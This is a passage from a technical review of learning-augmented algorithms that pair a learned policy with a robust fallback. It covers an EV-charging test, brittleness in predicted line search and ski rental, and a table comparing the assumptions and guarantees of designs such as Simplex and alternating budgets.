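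In an electric-vehicle charging test, the learned policy had trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. It earned an average reward of 1,540 on later days, when charging habits had changed, while the combined controller earned 1,951. The two did about equally well on days before the pandemic. The theorem holds for any method of lowering λ that respects the minimum decrease, so high entropy could speed up the handover. The entropy signal could not restore trust in the learned policy later, even if the policy became reliable again.

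Internal signals can still improve the trade-off between consistency and robustness. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) proves that a system that receives only the proposed actions can do better with good advice only by accepting a worse limit for bad advice. The paper's algorithm also uses the learned policy's Q-values, its estimates of the total future cost of each action. It can match a near-optimal learned policy and still come close to the robust policy's limit over a long run. That limit applies to expected cost and comes from the robust policy, so it doesn't depend on the Q-values being trustworthy. The result doesn't cover entropy, which contains no estimate of cost.

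### Optimal trade-offs can be brittle

Predictions are rarely exact, so an operator also needs to know what happens when they are slightly wrong. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Benomar and Perchet, 2025) calls an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small prediction error can raise its cost ratio to the worst-case limit.

The main example is a search for a target on a line. The searcher doesn't know the target's direction or distance, but has a prediction of its position. An earlier algorithm alternates directions, going twice as far each time, and sets its turning points so that one falls exactly at the predicted position. It travels at most 3 times the direct distance if the prediction is exact and at most 9 times if it is wrong. No deterministic algorithm can improve one of these limits without worsening the other.

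Suppose the prediction places the target 16 m to the right of the start. The searcher walks out 1, 2, 4 and 8 m, returning to the start each time, then walks right. If the target is at 16 m, the total is 30 + 16 = 46 m, or 2.9 times the direct distance. If it is at 16.01 m, the searcher turns round just before reaching it, returns to the start, searches 32 m to the left and comes back. The total is then 142 m, or 8.9 times the direct distance, so a prediction error of 1 cm roughly triples the distance walked.

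Benomar and Perchet reduce this problem by making the searcher aim a random distance beyond the prediction. With one setting, the limit on the average ratio rises from 3 to 4 for an exact prediction but is only 4.24 when the prediction falls short by 1%. The ratio still never exceeds 9. Brittleness can be avoided in some problems. In ski rental, where a skier chooses between renting and buying without knowing how long the season will last, they found algorithms with an optimal trade-off whose performance worsens gradually as the prediction error grows. The smoothest version did less well on average when the prediction was usually right about whether to rent or buy.

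Christianson and colleagues derive their alternating budgets from the same search problem, with the two algorithms replacing the two directions. But their limit is a multiple of the learned algorithm's actual cost, so it stays useful when a small prediction error raises that cost only slightly. An operator comparing two guarantees should check whether "consistent" refers to an exact prediction or to the learned algorithm's actual cost.

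### Assumptions and promises

Every guarantee in the table also assumes that the fallback is available when the system calls it, even if the fallback has to handle every decision.

| Design | What must be true | What it promises | What entropy can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold alone | The component is never badly wrong at low entropy | A limit on the worst loss, but only under that assumption | Decide when to defer |
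| Answer checking | The check never accepts a wrong answer | Every accepted answer is correct | Skip checks that will probably fail and call the fallback |
| Checking against a prediction | The prediction is never too optimistic | Every accepted action meets the condition | Choose a more cautious action |
| Simplex | The model includes every possible next state, and the fallback works from all recoverable states | The system stays safe | Hand over earlier |
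| CALF-Wrapper | The fallback can reach the goal from every state, and the critic has a maximum | The system eventually reaches the goal | Lower the chance of using the learned policy |
| Fixed cost budget | The fallback can finish from any state at a known maximum cost | The total stays within the budget | Call the fallback earlier, at a cost to the budget |
| Alternating budgets | The system can calculate what both algorithms would have cost | The total is at most a fixed multiple of either algorithm's cost | Nothing without a new proof |
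| Falling trust | The linear model is nearly right, and the learned policy's error shrinks near the target | The state eventually settles at the target | Speed up the handover |
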